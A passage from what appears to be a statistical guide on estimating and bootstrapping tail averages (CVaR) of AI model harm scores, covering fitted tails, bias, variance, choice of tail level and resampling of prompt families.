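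The case against smoothing isn't completely settled. In a 2004 preprint of the same paper, Chen reported that smoothing did reduce the variance if the quantile and the tail average used different bandwidths. Yu, Ally and colleagues (2010), in *Kernel quantile-based estimation of expected shortfall*, got good results by averaging smoothed quantiles above the tail level. They corrected the bias by computing the estimate with bandwidths h and √2·h and subtracting the second from twice the first. For normally distributed returns with a standard deviation of 0.1, 100 observations and a tail of 1%, the average error was −0.0027, compared with −0.0180 for Scaillet's estimator.

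Yu and colleagues compared the kernel methods with one another and with a fitted tail, but not with the plain tail average, so their results don't show that smoothing improves on it. They also measured bias, whereas Chen measured total error. For model evaluations, the possible gain from smoothing is small, and the evaluator would have to choose and justify a bandwidth. Smoothing makes the least sense for whole-number grades from 1 to 5, because no scores exist between them.

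### Estimating CVaR from a fitted tail

At very high tail levels, the sample may contain almost no scores from the tail. With 1,000 prompts and α = 0.999, k is 1 and the weighted estimate is the highest score. At α = 0.9999, k is 0.1 and the estimate is still the highest score, although the population's CVaR could be much higher.

A fitted tail avoids this by using scores below the quantile too. Its basis is a theorem that, for most common continuous distributions, the amounts by which scores exceed a high threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. This is the distribution with shape ξ (the tail index) and scale σ that Zhou used to compare models. To estimate CVaR with it:

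1. Choose a threshold u below the quantile, such as the 90th percentile of the scores, and count the N scores above it.
2. Subtract u from each of those N scores and fit ξ and σ to the results by maximum likelihood, which finds the parameters that make the data most probable.
3. Compute s = (N/n)/(1 − α), the size of the fitted tail relative to the tail of interest. The quantile is then Q = u + (σ/ξ)(s^ξ − 1), or u + σ ln(s) if ξ = 0.
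4. Compute CVaR = Q + (σ + ξ(Q − u))/(1 − ξ), which requires ξ < 1.

The last term is the average amount by which scores exceed Q under the fitted distribution. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 scores lie above u = 0.20 and that σ = 0.1. At α = 0.999, s is 100, and the estimate depends on ξ as follows:

| ξ | Quantile | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| −0.125 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| 0.2 | 0.96 | 1.27 |
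| 0.5 | 2.00 | 4.00 |

With 100 scores above the threshold and a true ξ near 0, the 95% margin of error on ξ is about ±0.2, so we could hardly tell the first three rows apart from the data. The last two rows are impossible for scores between 0 and 1. The method can therefore produce an estimate from few tail scores, but that estimate depends strongly on ξ, which is itself hard to estimate.

The threshold is also difficult to choose. If it is too high, few scores remain for the fit, and if it is too low, the generalised Pareto distribution may not describe the scores above it. Troop and colleagues (2019) automated the choice by trying 50 thresholds, starting at the 70th percentile, and selecting one with a series of goodness-of-fit tests. They discarded any threshold at which the estimate of ξ was above 0.9, because the division by 1 − ξ makes the CVaR estimate grow without bound as ξ approaches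 1.

### Simulation evidence on fitted tails

Troop and colleagues compared this procedure with the "at or above" average at α = 0.999, using samples of up to 5,000 observations from generalised Pareto, lognormal and Weibull distributions. In most cases the fitted tail did worse than the average in the smallest samples and better once the sample was large enough. As the sample grew, the fitted tail was closer to the truth in most runs before its root-mean-square error, which penalises large mistakes heavily, fell below the average's. This suggests that in small samples the fitted tail was often slightly better and occasionally far worse.

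The fitted tail is biased because the real tail is never exactly generalised Pareto and because this mismatch also distorts the estimates of ξ and σ. Troop, Godin and Yu (2021), in *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR*, estimate both biases and subtract them. They tested the corrected estimator at α = 0.998 on 15 heavy-tailed distributions, with 1,000 samples from each and sample sizes from 5,000 to 50,000. It had a lower root-mean-square error than both the sample average and the uncorrected fit, except in a few cases with 5,000 observations. The sample average had less bias for some distributions but varied more from sample to sample.

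Their confidence intervals were less dependable. The 95% intervals had close to 95% coverage for most distributions, but only 73% for one Burr distribution, even with 50,000 observations. That distribution's tail approaches the generalised Pareto shape slowly, so the program chose a high threshold, on average the 96th percentile, which made the estimates more variable. An evaluator with real data wouldn't know the true distribution, so they couldn't tell whether a 95% interval's actual coverage was that far below 95%.

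These results don't carry over to most model scores. The 2021 study assumes a tail with ξ > 0 and no upper limit, and it leaves lighter tails to future work. Several of its test distributions have infinite variance, which makes sample averages very erratic, but scores between 0 and 1 always have finite variance. In *Nonparametric estimation of conditional value-at-risk and expected shortfall*, Martins-Filho, Yao and Torero (2016) also provide a bias correction, which they consider necessary for valid inference, but they too assume that the distribution has no upper limit.

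A negative ξ can describe a bounded tail, but the fit can be poor when many scores lie close to the bound. Zhou's estimates of ξ from raw Detoxify scores were close to 1 or above it. Step 4 would give a very large CVaR for ξ just below 1 and no valid CVaR for ξ of 1 or more.

Zhou's fits improved on the stretched scale ln(s/(1 − s)), where s is the score, but converting a CVaR from that scale back to the original doesn't give the CVaR of the scores. Scores of 0.50 and 0.99 average 0.745, but averaging them on the stretched scale and converting the result back gives 0.909. The evaluator should draw many values from the fitted tail, convert each one to the original scale and average the worst of them. This keeps the estimate below 1, though it still relies on the fitted shape beyond the observed scores.

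A fitted tail can also give inaccurate estimates when the distribution has no upper limit. Yu and colleagues included a fitted tail in their comparison, which used 100 observations from such distributions. For normally distributed returns at a tail of 5%, the fitted tail underestimated CVaR by 0.0134 on average, while the best kernel method was off by 0.0014.

### Matching the estimator to the data

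The weighted estimator is the best default for model evaluations. It applies the definition of CVaR to the sample without assuming anything about the tail's shape, and it works for continuous scores, tied grades and any tail level. If k is a whole number, the mean of the k highest scores gives the same value and is easier to explain. The "at or above" average is worth computing only to reproduce an earlier result that used it.

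The weighted estimator also works when prompts have unequal weights, as in a benchmark reweighted to match real traffic. The evaluator goes down the sorted list until the weights add up to 1 − α, counting only part of the last prompt's weight if necessary. Suppose prompt 20 of condition A represents 2% of traffic and prompt 19 represents 10%. At α = 0.95, the tail contains all of prompt 20's weight and 3 percentage points of prompt 19's, so CVaR is (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.03 × 0.60)/0.05 = 0.72.

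A fitted tail is worth trying when the outcome has no practical upper limit, such as the financial loss from an AI agent's mistakes, and the tail level is so high that only a few observations lie beyond it. The fit still needs a sample large enough to put hundreds of observations above the threshold where it starts. The evaluator should report the result for several thresholds next to the plain tail average, so readers can see how much of the estimate comes from extrapolation.

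When scores lie between 0 and 1 and only two or three outputs fall in the tail, lowering the tail level or adding prompts usually helps more than changing the estimator. If neither is possible, the evaluator can list the highest scores individually, which takes no more space than reporting a fitted CVaR and its assumptions.

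## Sampling error and the choice of tail level

A CVaR computed from a sample is too low on average, and it varies more from sample to sample than a mean does. Both errors depend heavily on the tail count, k = n(1 − α). Raising α from 0.95 to 0.99 focuses on worse outputs but leaves a fifth as many to average, so the choice of tail level depends partly on how much error is acceptable.

### Why the estimate is too low on average

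The minimum formula explains the bias. In a sample, the expression to minimise is q + (1/k) × the sum of (x − q)⁺. If q were fixed in advance, the expected value of this expression would equal the population's value at the same q. But the estimator picks whichever q gives the lowest value in that sample, and this can't be higher than the value at the true quantile, which is correct on average. Hence

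E[estimated CVaR] ≤ true CVaR.

The expected value of a minimum is at most the minimum of the expected values. The argument also holds when scores are tied or dependent.

The exponential distribution makes the size of the bias easy to calculate. The share of scores above x is e^(−x), so the 0.95 quantile is ln 20 = 2.996. Scores above any point exceed it by 1 on average, so CVaR is 3.996. In a sample of 20 the tail contains only the highest score, whose expected value is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/20 = 3.598. Larger samples do better:

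| Sample size | Tail count | Average estimate | Bias | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 3.60 | −0.40 | 1.26 |
| 100 | 5 | 3.90 | −0.09 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 3.99 | −0.01 | 0.20 |

The standard error is the standard deviation of the estimate across repeated samples. It shrinks as 1/√n, while the bias usually shrinks as 1/n, so the bias matters mainly in small samples. For continuous scores, the bias is approximately −α/(2n·f(q)), where f(q) is the density of scores at the quantile. Model scores are often sparse near the edge of the tail, which makes f(q) small and the bias larger.

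A small benchmark therefore makes a model look slightly safer than a large one does. In the table, the average CVaR estimate for the same distribution is 0.08 lower with 100 prompts than with 1,000. Using the same number of prompts for two conditions removes most of this problem if their tails have similar shapes.

### Correcting the bias

*A Note on Nonparametric Estimation of the CTE* (Ko, Russo and Shyamalkumar, 2009) proves that no unbiased estimator exists unless one assumes a particular form for the distribution. *Bias correction for estimated distortion risk measure using the bootstrap* (Kim, 2010) shows that the downward bias also affects a wider class of measures, including the spectral measures described earlier.

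Kim and Hardy (2007), in *Quantifying and Correcting the Bias in Estimated Risk Measures*, used the bootstrap to correct the bias approximately. If T is the CVaR of the original sample and T* is the average CVaR over many resamples, then T* − T estimates the bias, and subtracting it from T gives 2T − T*. For condition A at α = 0.90, T is 0.75 and T* is 0.626, so the corrected estimate is 0.874. Kim and Hardy proved that T* is lower than T when k is a whole number, so the correction moves the estimate in the right direction. They computed T* with an exact formula, which avoids the random error of resampling.

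The correction was tested on three models of insurance losses, with 20,000 samples of 200 losses from each. At α = 0.95, the uncorrected estimate was between 1.3% and 2.7% too low on average, and the correction cut the bias to less than 0.1%. But it made the estimates more variable, and the root-mean-square error rose slightly for all three models, in one case from 17.10% to 17.27% of the true value. With 1,000 losses per sample, the errors before and after correction were almost identical.

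Kim and Hardy cite Efron and Tibshirani's rule of thumb that a bias correction is worth using if the estimated bias is more than a quarter of the bootstrap standard error. For condition A at α = 0.90, the ratio is about 0.5, which is above this threshold. At α = 0.95 the ratio is higher, but the corrected CVaR is 1.06, which is impossible for scores between 0 and 1. For most model evaluations, it is better to leave the estimate uncorrected, report the tail count and compare conditions on equal numbers of prompts.

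### The large-sample variance

The minimum formula also leads to a standard error. The expression is nearly flat around its lowest point, so using the sample quantile instead of the true one barely changes the result in a large sample. The estimate then behaves like q plus the average of (x − q)⁺/(1 − α), with q fixed at the true quantile. This is an ordinary average of n terms, so if the scores are independent, its variance is

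Var((X − q)⁺)/(n(1 − α)²).

The excess (X − q)⁺ is zero for a share α of scores and averages CVaR − q for the rest. Its variance therefore has two parts, one from differences among the tail scores and one from whether a score falls in the tail at all. Separating them gives the formula of Manistre and Hancock (2005), in *Variance of the CTE Estimator*:

variance of estimated CVaR ≈ [Var(X | X > q) + α(CVaR − q)²]/(n(1 − α)).

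The first term alone would be the variance of an ordinary average of k scores. *Summary of "Variance of the CTE Estimator"* (2008) explains that the second term is there because the evaluator has to estimate where the tail begins. By chance, some samples contain too many severe outputs and others too few, which shifts that estimate.

An evaluator can easily leave out the second term by mistake, by dividing the standard deviation of the 50 worst scores by √50, as for any other mean. *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions* (2010) warns that treating the quantile as known in this way understates the error. For 1,000 exponential scores at α = 0.95, the two terms in the brackets are 1 and 0.95. The full standard error is 0.198, but the first term alone gives 0.141, which makes the interval 28% too narrow.

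Knowing the true quantile wouldn't always help, though. Zwingmann and Holzmann point out that adding up the scores above it and dividing by k can be less precise than using the sample quantile. The number of scores above the true quantile varies from sample to sample, but the divisor is fixed. In the exponential example, the standard error with this method would be 0.57.

CVaR is usually harder to estimate than the quantile at the same level, and *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions* notes that it is typically much harder for heavy-tailed distributions. In the exponential example the quantile's standard error is 0.138, but calculating it requires the density at the quantile, which is difficult to estimate in the tail. Manistre and Hancock consider CVaR easier to work with because its standard error can be calculated without that density.

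### When the formula fails

The formula assumes that the scores are independent, that the tail has a finite variance and that the quantile is unique. Zwingmann and Holzmann proved that it doesn't require a smooth density at the quantile, but their theorem excludes ties there. The argument above allows ties as long as the quantile is unique, so an evaluator with tied grades can use the version with Var((X − q)⁺). The two-term version is wrong when scores are tied at q, because the fraction of scores above q is then less than 1 − α.

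Even when the formula is valid, it may need a very large sample to be accurate. Zwingmann and Holzmann simulated a distribution whose density falls to zero at the quantile, a smooth version of a gap between mild and severe outputs. Across 5,000 samples of each size, the estimated tail was on average too mild by about a third of a standard deviation with 100 observations, and by about 9% of a standard deviation with a million.

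The quantile is not unique if the population has a gap in its scores exactly at the edge of the tail. This happens in the earlier example of pass/fail scores with a failure rate of exactly 5% and α = 0.95, where the true CVaR is 1. A sample of 1,000 gives an estimate of 1 if it contains at least 50 failures and a lower estimate otherwise, so the estimate is never too high. It averages about 0.945, and the bias shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. An interval of two standard errors on either side of the estimate makes little sense here.

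Small samples often have a gap at exactly that point, although few populations do. For condition A at α = 0.90, the gap runs from 0.20 to 0.60. The formula gives a standard error of 0.38 with q at the lower end and 0.15 with q at the upper end, while the bootstrap gives about 0.24. None of these estimates is very reliable, because only two scores are in the tail.

Very heavy tails are a problem only for outcomes without an upper limit. If the tail index ξ is 0.5 or more, the variance is infinite, but any sample still produces a finite standard error, which will be misleading. If ξ is 1 or more, the mean is infinite too and CVaR doesn't exist.

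### How precision depends on the level

For 1,000 independent exponential scores, the large-sample formula gives:

| α | Tail count | True CVaR | Standard error | Standard error as a share of CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the mean) | 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 3.2% |
| 0.90 | 100 | 3.30 | 0.14 | 4.2% |
| 0.95 | 50 | 4.00 | 0.20 | 4.9% |
| 0.975 | 25 | 4.69 | 0.28 | 6.0% |
| 0.99 | 10 | 5.61 | 0.45 | 8.0% |

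Getting the standard error at α = 0.99 down to 0.14 would take about 10,500 scores.

Benchmarks are often too small for the higher levels. Angell and colleagues used 313 harmful requests, Entesari and Fazlyab used 700 prompts and SHARP has 901. The tail counts for these and some other sizes are:

| Prompts | α = 0.90 | α = 0.95 | α = 0.975 | α = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1 |
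| 313 | 31 | 16 | 8 | 3 |
| 700 | 70 | 35 | 17.5 | 7 |
| 901 | 90 | 45 | 22.5 | 9 |
| 5,000 | 500 | 250 | 125 | 50 |
| 30,000 | 3,000 | 1,500 | 750 | 300 |

Entesari and Fazlyab's 99th percentile of harm scores therefore depends on the seven highest of 700 scores. For their method on the sentiment task, they report this percentile with a margin of ±0.005. That margin is the standard deviation across three training runs, all tested on the same 700 prompts, so it doesn't include the error from the choice of prompts.

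For scores between 0 and 1, the large-sample formula gives a standard error of at most √(α/k), whatever the distribution. This bound is 0.38 for k = 7 at α = 0.99, 0.14 for k = 50 at α = 0.95, and 0.05 for k = 380 at α = 0.95. Most evaluations will have a smaller standard error. For example, if the tail scores are spread evenly between 0.2 and 1, the standard error with k = 50 at α = 0.95 is about 0.06.

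### Arguments for a particular level

The best reason for choosing a tail level is that the corresponding share of outputs matters in use. A person who sends a chatbot 20 prompts a day will get a reply from its worst 5% about once a day, and one from its worst 1% about once every five days. A wide tail dilutes a much rarer failure by averaging it with ordinary scores. Suppose one reply in 1,000 scores 0.9 and the rest score 0.05. CVaR is 0.067 at α = 0.95, 0.135 at α = 0.99 and 0.90 at α = 0.999. Only the last matches the failure's score, but getting 50 scores in that tail would require 50,000 prompts.

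The number of runs an evaluator can do therefore limits the choice of tail level. Insurers had the same problem with slow simulations, and Kim and Hardy mention that 1,000 runs could take more than 20 hours. An evaluator can start from the largest acceptable standard error, work out how many scores the tail must contain, and see which levels are possible with the runs available. If the level that matters in use isn't among them, the evaluator should say that the test can't measure failures that rare, because a result at a lower level isn't a substitute.

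Some evaluators choose a level because other studies used it, but two CVaRs at α = 0.95 are comparable only if the prompts, scorer and output sampling method also match. Even then, publishing the individual scores is more useful than adopting a common level, because it lets others compute CVaR at any level.

A high tail level is also of little use for comparing conditions if most of the tail is already close to the maximum score, as in Entesari and Fazlyab's results for Llama-3.1-8B.

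With about 1,000 prompts, α = 0.95 is a sensible default because it puts about 50 outputs in the tail, few enough for someone to read. With only a few hundred prompts, α = 0.90 is safer.

### Why banks use 97.5%

The Bank for International Settlements rules require banks to compute expected shortfall daily at α = 0.975. The rules were a response to the financial crisis, when, according to the Basel Committee, banks' capital for trading was too small to absorb their losses.

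The 0.975 level keeps the new measure close to the old one, the 0.99 quantile. For normally distributed losses, CVaR at α = 0.975 is 2.34 standard deviations above the mean, and the 0.99 quantile is 2.33. Banks could therefore switch to a measure that responds to the size of extreme losses without a large change in the result for ordinary portfolios.

This reasoning doesn't apply to model evaluations, because evaluators have no earlier rule to match and the two measures can differ widely when scores are skewed. If a model scores 0.9 on 0.5% of outputs and 0.05 on the rest, its 0.99 quantile is 0.05 and its CVaR at α = 0.975 is 0.22.

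The same percentage can also cover very different numbers of events. The worst 2.5% of a bank's trading days is about six days a year, but for a chatbot that writes a million replies a day, the worst 2.5% would be 25,000 replies a day. Banks also scale their figures to reflect how long they would need to sell their positions, and the original proposal called for calibrating the calculation to a period of severe financial stress, according to CMS's *BIS* (2012), a law firm's summary. Using the percentage without the rest of the calculation therefore doesn't reproduce the banks' standard of caution.

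### Fixing the level before seeing the results

An evaluator who tries several levels and reports the most striking result will find false differences too often. Suppose two models have identical exponential score distributions, and the evaluator compares their CVaRs at α = 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99, testing each difference at the 5% significance level. In large samples, the chance of at least one false positive is about 9%. It would be 14% if the three tests were independent, but the tails overlap, so the errors are correlated, with a correlation of 0.95 between the first two levels and 0.68 between the first and the last. For the same reason, agreement between the results at α = 0.90 and α = 0.95 is only weak confirmation.

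More levels, scorers and subsets of prompts increase the risk further. Zhou's false lead at the 97th percentile was of this kind.

The choice can also decide which model looks safer. On the sentiment task, Entesari and Fazlyab list percentiles of harm scores for Qwen-3.5-4B, both for the original model and after training with their method:

| Percentile | Original model | After training with their method |
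|---|---|---|
| 50th | 0.365 | 0.272 |
| 75th | 0.531 | 0.494 |
| 90th | 0.707 | 0.726 |
| 95th | 0.824 | 0.827 |
| 99th | 0.938 | 0.947 |

The trained model looks safer at the median and slightly worse from the 90th percentile up. The differences at the upper percentiles are small enough to be noise, but an author who reported only one row could make the model look either safer or worse. Entesari and Fazlyab avoid this by reporting all the rows.

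Before running the evaluation, the evaluator should write down one main level, the estimator and any other levels to report. A pilot on separate prompts can reveal saturation in time to change the plan. The plan can also include a fallback, such as "use α = 0.95, or α = 0.80 if more than 5% of the baseline model's outputs get the maximum score". The evaluator can add another level after seeing the results, but should say when they chose it and keep the original figure.

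Reporting results at several tail levels, as SHARP does, is good practice if every planned level is included, even those where the difference vanishes or reverses. Each result should come with its tail count and a confidence interval. The main conclusion should come from the main level, and the other levels should be used to check whether it depends on that choice.

If the conclusion is instead about the whole sweep of tail levels, for example that one model is safer at one or more of them, the intervals need to be wider. An evaluator can calculate how much wider from the joint distribution of CVaR estimates at several levels, which Zwingmann and Holzmann derive. In the exponential example with three levels, intervals extending about 2.2 standard errors on either side of each estimate, instead of the usual 1.96, would contain all three true values in 95% of large samples.

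## Bootstrap intervals for one condition

The simplest interval for CVaR extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. It assumes that estimates scatter symmetrically around the true value, which is true of tail averages only in very large samples. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, calculates that even for the mean of exponential scores, it takes about 5,000 observations to bring the interval's miss rate on each side within a tenth of the intended 2.5%. CVaR's error depends on the excess (x − q)⁺, which has a skewness of 9.4 for exponential scores at α = 0.95, compared with 2 for the scores themselves. The required sample grows with the square of the skewness, so the same accuracy would take very roughly 110,000 prompts. Evaluators can use the bootstrap instead, because it estimates the asymmetry from the data.

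### Resampling the whole calculation

Let T be the CVaR of the observed scores, computed with the weighted estimator. The bootstrap procedure is the same as for a mean, except that in each resample the evaluator sorts the drawn scores and averages the worst 1 − α fraction of them to get T*. The methods below turn the 10,000 or so values of T* into an interval.

Each resample needs its own quantile as the cutoff, because reusing the original sample's quantile leaves out the uncertainty about where the tail begins. For condition A at α = 0.90, reusing it means averaging the drawn scores above 0.20. About 12% of resamples contain no such scores, and the rest give an interval from 0.60 to 0.90, which is far too narrow. The problem also affects large samples. With 1,000 exponential scores and α = 0.95, reusing the original cutoff would reduce the coverage of a 95% interval to about 84%.

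Adding up the scores above the old cutoff and dividing by k causes the opposite problem. A resample with three copies of 0.90 and none of 0.60 would have a "CVaR" of 1.35. With a fixed q, only the minimum formula works, and its result is reliable only in large samples.

### Four kinds of interval

Let Q*(p) be the value that a share p of the T* values do not exceed. The percentile interval takes the middle 95% of them:

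[Q*(0.025), Q*(0.975)].

The percentile interval does not correct for bias. The sample CVaR is too low on average, and resampled CVaRs are on average lower than the sample CVaR by roughly the same amount. With 100 exponential scores at α = 0.95, the sample CVaR has a bias of −0.09, so the centre of the percentile interval is about 0.18 too low on average.

The basic interval reverses the resampling errors. If the T* values tend to fall below T, then T probably falls below the truth, so the interval moves up:

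[2T − Q*(0.975), 2T − Q*(0.025)].

This corrects the bias but can produce impossible values. It also assumes that the errors have the same spread whatever the true CVaR is, but a sample that misses the severe outputs has a low CVaR and a small apparent error. Hesterberg recommends intervals that extend further upward in such cases.

The studentised interval, also called the bootstrap t, addresses the changing spread. It needs a standard error s for the original sample and another, s*, for each resample, for example from the large-sample formula. With t* = (T* − T)/s*, and t*(p) as the value that a share p of the t* values do not exceed, the interval is

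[T − s·t*(0.975), T − s·t*(0.025)].

The bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) interval keeps the T* values but chooses different percentiles:

[Q*(p₁), Q*(p₂)], where p = Φ(z₀ + (z₀ + z)/(1 − a(z₀ + z))).

Φ is the standard normal distribution function, and z is −1.96 for p₁ and 1.96 for p₂. The bias term z₀ is the normal quantile for the share of T* values below T, so it is zero when that share is a half. The acceleration a measures how quickly the standard error changes with the true value. To estimate it, the evaluator leaves out one score at a time, recomputes CVaR, and subtracts each result from the average of all n results to get the differences dᵢ. Then a = Σdᵢ³/(6(Σdᵢ²)^1.5). Leaving out one of 20 scores changes k from 2 to 1.9. An estimator that rounds k down would then switch from averaging two scores to reporting one, but the weighted estimator avoids this jump.

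In Indeed's tests, BCa made no measurable difference for accuracy, but it raised coverage for Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement, by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points. Indeed warns that BCa's corrections are noisiest in small, skewed samples, where they matter most.

*A Residual Bootstrap for Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Beutner, Heinemann and Smeekes, 2020) finds that an "equal-tailed percentile" interval has too little coverage, while a "reversed-tails" interval is accurate. Interval names vary between fields, but in econometrics these two usually mean the basic and percentile intervals respectively, so the result probably favours the percentile interval. This is only indirect evidence about tail averages, because the paper's "conditional value-at-risk" is a quantile of future returns given past ones.

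Troop and colleagues describe a percentile interval, but their printed formula for its upper end gives the 47.5th percentile instead of the 97.5th. For condition A at α = 0.90, their endpoints would give an interval from 0.135 to 0.60, which doesn't contain the estimate of 0.75.

### Condition A worked exactly

With 20 scores and k = 2, simple probability replaces the random resampling. CVaR in each resample is the average of its two highest scores:

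| Two highest scores in the resample | CVaR | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.90 | 0.90 | 26.4% |
| 0.90 and 0.60 | 0.75 | 24.2% |
| 0.90 and a score of 0.20 or less | at most 0.55 | 13.5% |
| 0.60 and 0.60 | 0.60 | 10.2% |
| 0.60 and a score of 0.20 or less | at most 0.40 | 13.5% |
| both 0.20 or less | at most 0.20 | 12.2% |

About 1.6% of resamples have a CVaR below 0.135, and 2.6% have one of 0.135 or less, so the 2.5th percentile is 0.135. The 97.5th percentile is 0.90. The four methods give:

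| Interval | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 0.135 | 0.90 |
| Basic | 0.60 | 1.365 |
| Studentised | −∞ | ∞ |
| BCa | 0.16, 0.36 or 0.525 | 0.90 |

The percentile interval runs from nearly harmless to as bad as the worst output in the sample. It is too wide to be of much use in deciding whether to deploy the model, but it shows how uncertain an estimate based on two tail scores is.

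The studentised interval is infinite because s* is zero whenever the three highest scores in a resample are equal. In 7.5% of resamples, 0.90 appears at least three times, which makes t* infinitely large. In another 3.1%, 0.60 appears at least three times and 0.90 not at all, which makes t* infinitely negative. Both shares are above 2.5%, so neither end of the interval is finite.

The lower end of the BCa interval depends on how the evaluator counts ties, because 24% of the T* values equal T exactly. It is 0.16 if the evaluator counts none of these ties as below T, 0.36 if half and 0.525 if all. With continuous scores and a large tail, such ties are rare and the choice hardly matters.

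The basic interval's upper end of 1.365 is impossible for scores between 0 and 1. One remedy is to convert each CVaR to ln(CVaR/(1 − CVaR)), compute the basic interval on that scale and convert its ends back, which gives 0.50 to 0.98. This rescales the CVaRs only after they are computed, so the tail is unchanged. But Hesterberg warns that when an interval depends on the scale, an analyst can choose the scale to get the answer they want. The percentile interval doesn't have this problem, because computing it on any order-preserving scale and converting back gives the same interval.

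At α = 0.95 the tail holds one score, so the CVaR of a resample is its maximum. A resample omits the sample's largest score, 0.90, with probability 0.95²⁰ = 0.36. In the other 64% of resamples, T* equals T. The percentile interval is 0.15 to 0.90, so its upper end equals the estimate. No percentile or BCa interval can extend above the sample's maximum.

BCa is a reasonable choice for most evaluations with at least a few dozen continuous scores in the tail, and the percentile interval is a simpler alternative. If the two intervals differ noticeably, the tail is probably too small or too skewed for either to be reliable.

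### When the bootstrap is valid

The bootstrap works for CVaR in large samples because CVaR then averages many sorted scores, and repeating or omitting any one of them changes it only slightly. *Functional delta-method for the bootstrap of uniformly quasi-Hadamard differentiable functionals* (Beutner and Zähle, 2016) proves that, as the sample grows, the distribution of T* − T approaches the distribution of T's error. The result requires that the score distribution's tails not be too heavy, which is always true for scores between 0 and 1.

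The theorem also covers the Bayesian bootstrap, which gives each observation a random continuous weight instead of a whole number of copies. Another version of the bootstrap draws blocks of neighbouring observations to handle dependent sequences, such as consecutive scores from a deployed chatbot's logs.

The bootstrap can also give intervals for spectral measures. *Functional delta-method for the bootstrap of quasi-Hadamard differentiable functionals* (2015) proves its validity for a class of risk measures that includes them, and notes that older results on weighted averages of sorted data already covered independent observations. *A Residual Bootstrap for Conditional Expected Shortfall* (2018) proves a similar result for tail averages in models of market volatility. Its bootstrap recomputes the quantile in every resample, so the number of tail observations stays the same.

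These theorems assume a fixed α, so that k grows with n. They do not apply when an evaluator raises α as the benchmark grows, keeping only a handful of scores in the tail. With 10,000 prompts and α = 0.9999, k is still 1, and 63% of resamples have exactly the same maximum as the original sample. Fresh samples from the population would almost never have that same maximum if scores are continuous. Hesterberg writes that the bootstrap "fails altogether" for the maximum and works poorly for any statistic that depends on a few observations.

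The bootstrap also fails when the tail has infinite variance, which can happen with outcomes such as financial losses. A single huge loss then dominates the sample. T* depends mainly on how many copies of that loss each resample contains, and drawing more resamples does not fix this.

A population with a gap exactly at the edge of the tail causes a different problem, because the estimate's error is then not approximately normal even in large samples. *Inference on Directionally Differentiable Functions* (2014) proves that the standard bootstrap fails whenever this happens. The earlier example of pass/fail scores with a failure rate of exactly 5% is such a case at α = 0.95.

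In this example the failure happens to be harmless. The estimate can err only downwards, so the percentile interval contains the true CVaR of 1 in about 97.5% of large samples. If severe scores vary, the true CVaR can lie below the maximum, and this protection is lost. The downward bias then shrinks no faster than the standard error, so a percentile interval tends to be too low even with a very large sample.

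### How many resamples

Extra resamples steady the ends of the interval but can't make up for a small sample. Hesterberg recommends 10,000 for routine use, and about 15,000 to keep the tail probability at each end of a percentile interval within a tenth of 2.5%. The second figure comes from requiring

1.96 × √(0.025 × 0.975/r) ≤ 0.0025,

where r is the number of resamples. An interval that uses only the bootstrap's standard error needs about 5,000. In 1993, when computers were slower, Efron, who invented the bootstrap, suggested that 1,000 was enough for intervals and 200 for standard errors.

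For condition A, a run of 10,000 resamples usually gives the exact lower end of 0.135, but about one run in five gives 0.14 or 0.15. This error of at most 0.015 is tiny compared with the interval's width of 0.765.

With a small number of resamples r, some intervals come out too short and others too long, so coverage doesn't necessarily fall. Hesterberg compares this to flipping a coin to choose between a 94% and a 96% interval. Two people with the same data could then reach different conclusions, which is easy to avoid by increasing r because resampling requires no new model outputs. If an endpoint lies close to a decision threshold, the evaluator should increase r until the decision stops changing with the random seed.

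### What to resample

The calculations so far treat each score as independent of the others. Many safety benchmarks break this assumption because they contain several versions of the same request. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) expands 200 harmful requests into 60 languages, with three wordings per language and up to five sets of details for each wording. This gives up to 900 harmful variants per request and up to 180,000 in total.

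At α = 0.95, a tail of 9,000 prompts could come from just 10 of the 200 original requests. An evaluator who resampled individual prompts would treat those 9,000 scores as independent evidence and get an interval that was much too narrow. To avoid this, the evaluator can resample by family, which means drawing 200 original requests with replacement, taking every variant of each one drawn, and computing CVaR over the combined list. Neuwinger and colleagues similarly keep all descendants of a request on the same side when they split their data into training and test sets. They report attack success rates, so their results do not show how wide an interval for CVaR would be.

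A standard error can allow for families in a similar way. With G families of equal size, it is the standard deviation of the family averages of the excess (x − q)⁺, divided by (1 − α)√G. If 1,000 prompts form 100 families of 10, and the excesses within a family have a correlation of 0.3, the standard error is √(1 + 9 × 0.3) = 1.9 times as large as for independent prompts. This calculation uses the correlation between the excesses, not between the scores, which can be highly correlated just because most variants score near zero in some families and slightly higher in others. The number of families in the tail is worth reporting next to k.

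The right unit to resample depends on the claim. If the claim is about these 60 languages, the bootstrap keeps the languages fixed and resamples only the requests. A claim about untested languages would also have to account for the choice of languages, and these 60 were chosen deliberately rather than at random.

Some benchmarks fix the number of prompts in each category, such as 50 on weapons and 50 on fraud. Resampling within each category preserves those numbers, but it makes intervals too narrow when categories are small. Hesterberg describes a survey of welfare cheating with only two people in each group, where the bootstrap standard error for the mean would have been √(1/2) times what it should be, or about 29% too small.

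### Repeated generations of one prompt

Several outputs for one prompt also form a group. Indeed compared five ways of resampling such groups, using the simulated classifier with 70% accuracy from the earlier coverage check. With 200 inputs, the 95% intervals had these properties:

| Scheme | Runs per input | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resample inputs | 1 | 96.0% | 0.127 |
| Resample inputs, then draw one run for each | 5 | 100.0% | 0.127 |
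| Resample inputs and keep all their runs | 5 | 95.2% | 0.059 |
| Two-stage: resample inputs, then the runs within each | 5 | 98.9% | 0.078 |
| Reduce each input to its most common answer, then resample inputs | 5 | 0.0% | 0.089 |

Keeping all the runs together was clearly best. Drawing one run per input discards most of the data in each resample, so the interval is as wide as it would be with only one run. Taking the most common of several answers measures a different quantity, because that answer is right more often than a single answer. Replacing single generations with prompt averages before computing CVaR also changes the quantity being measured.

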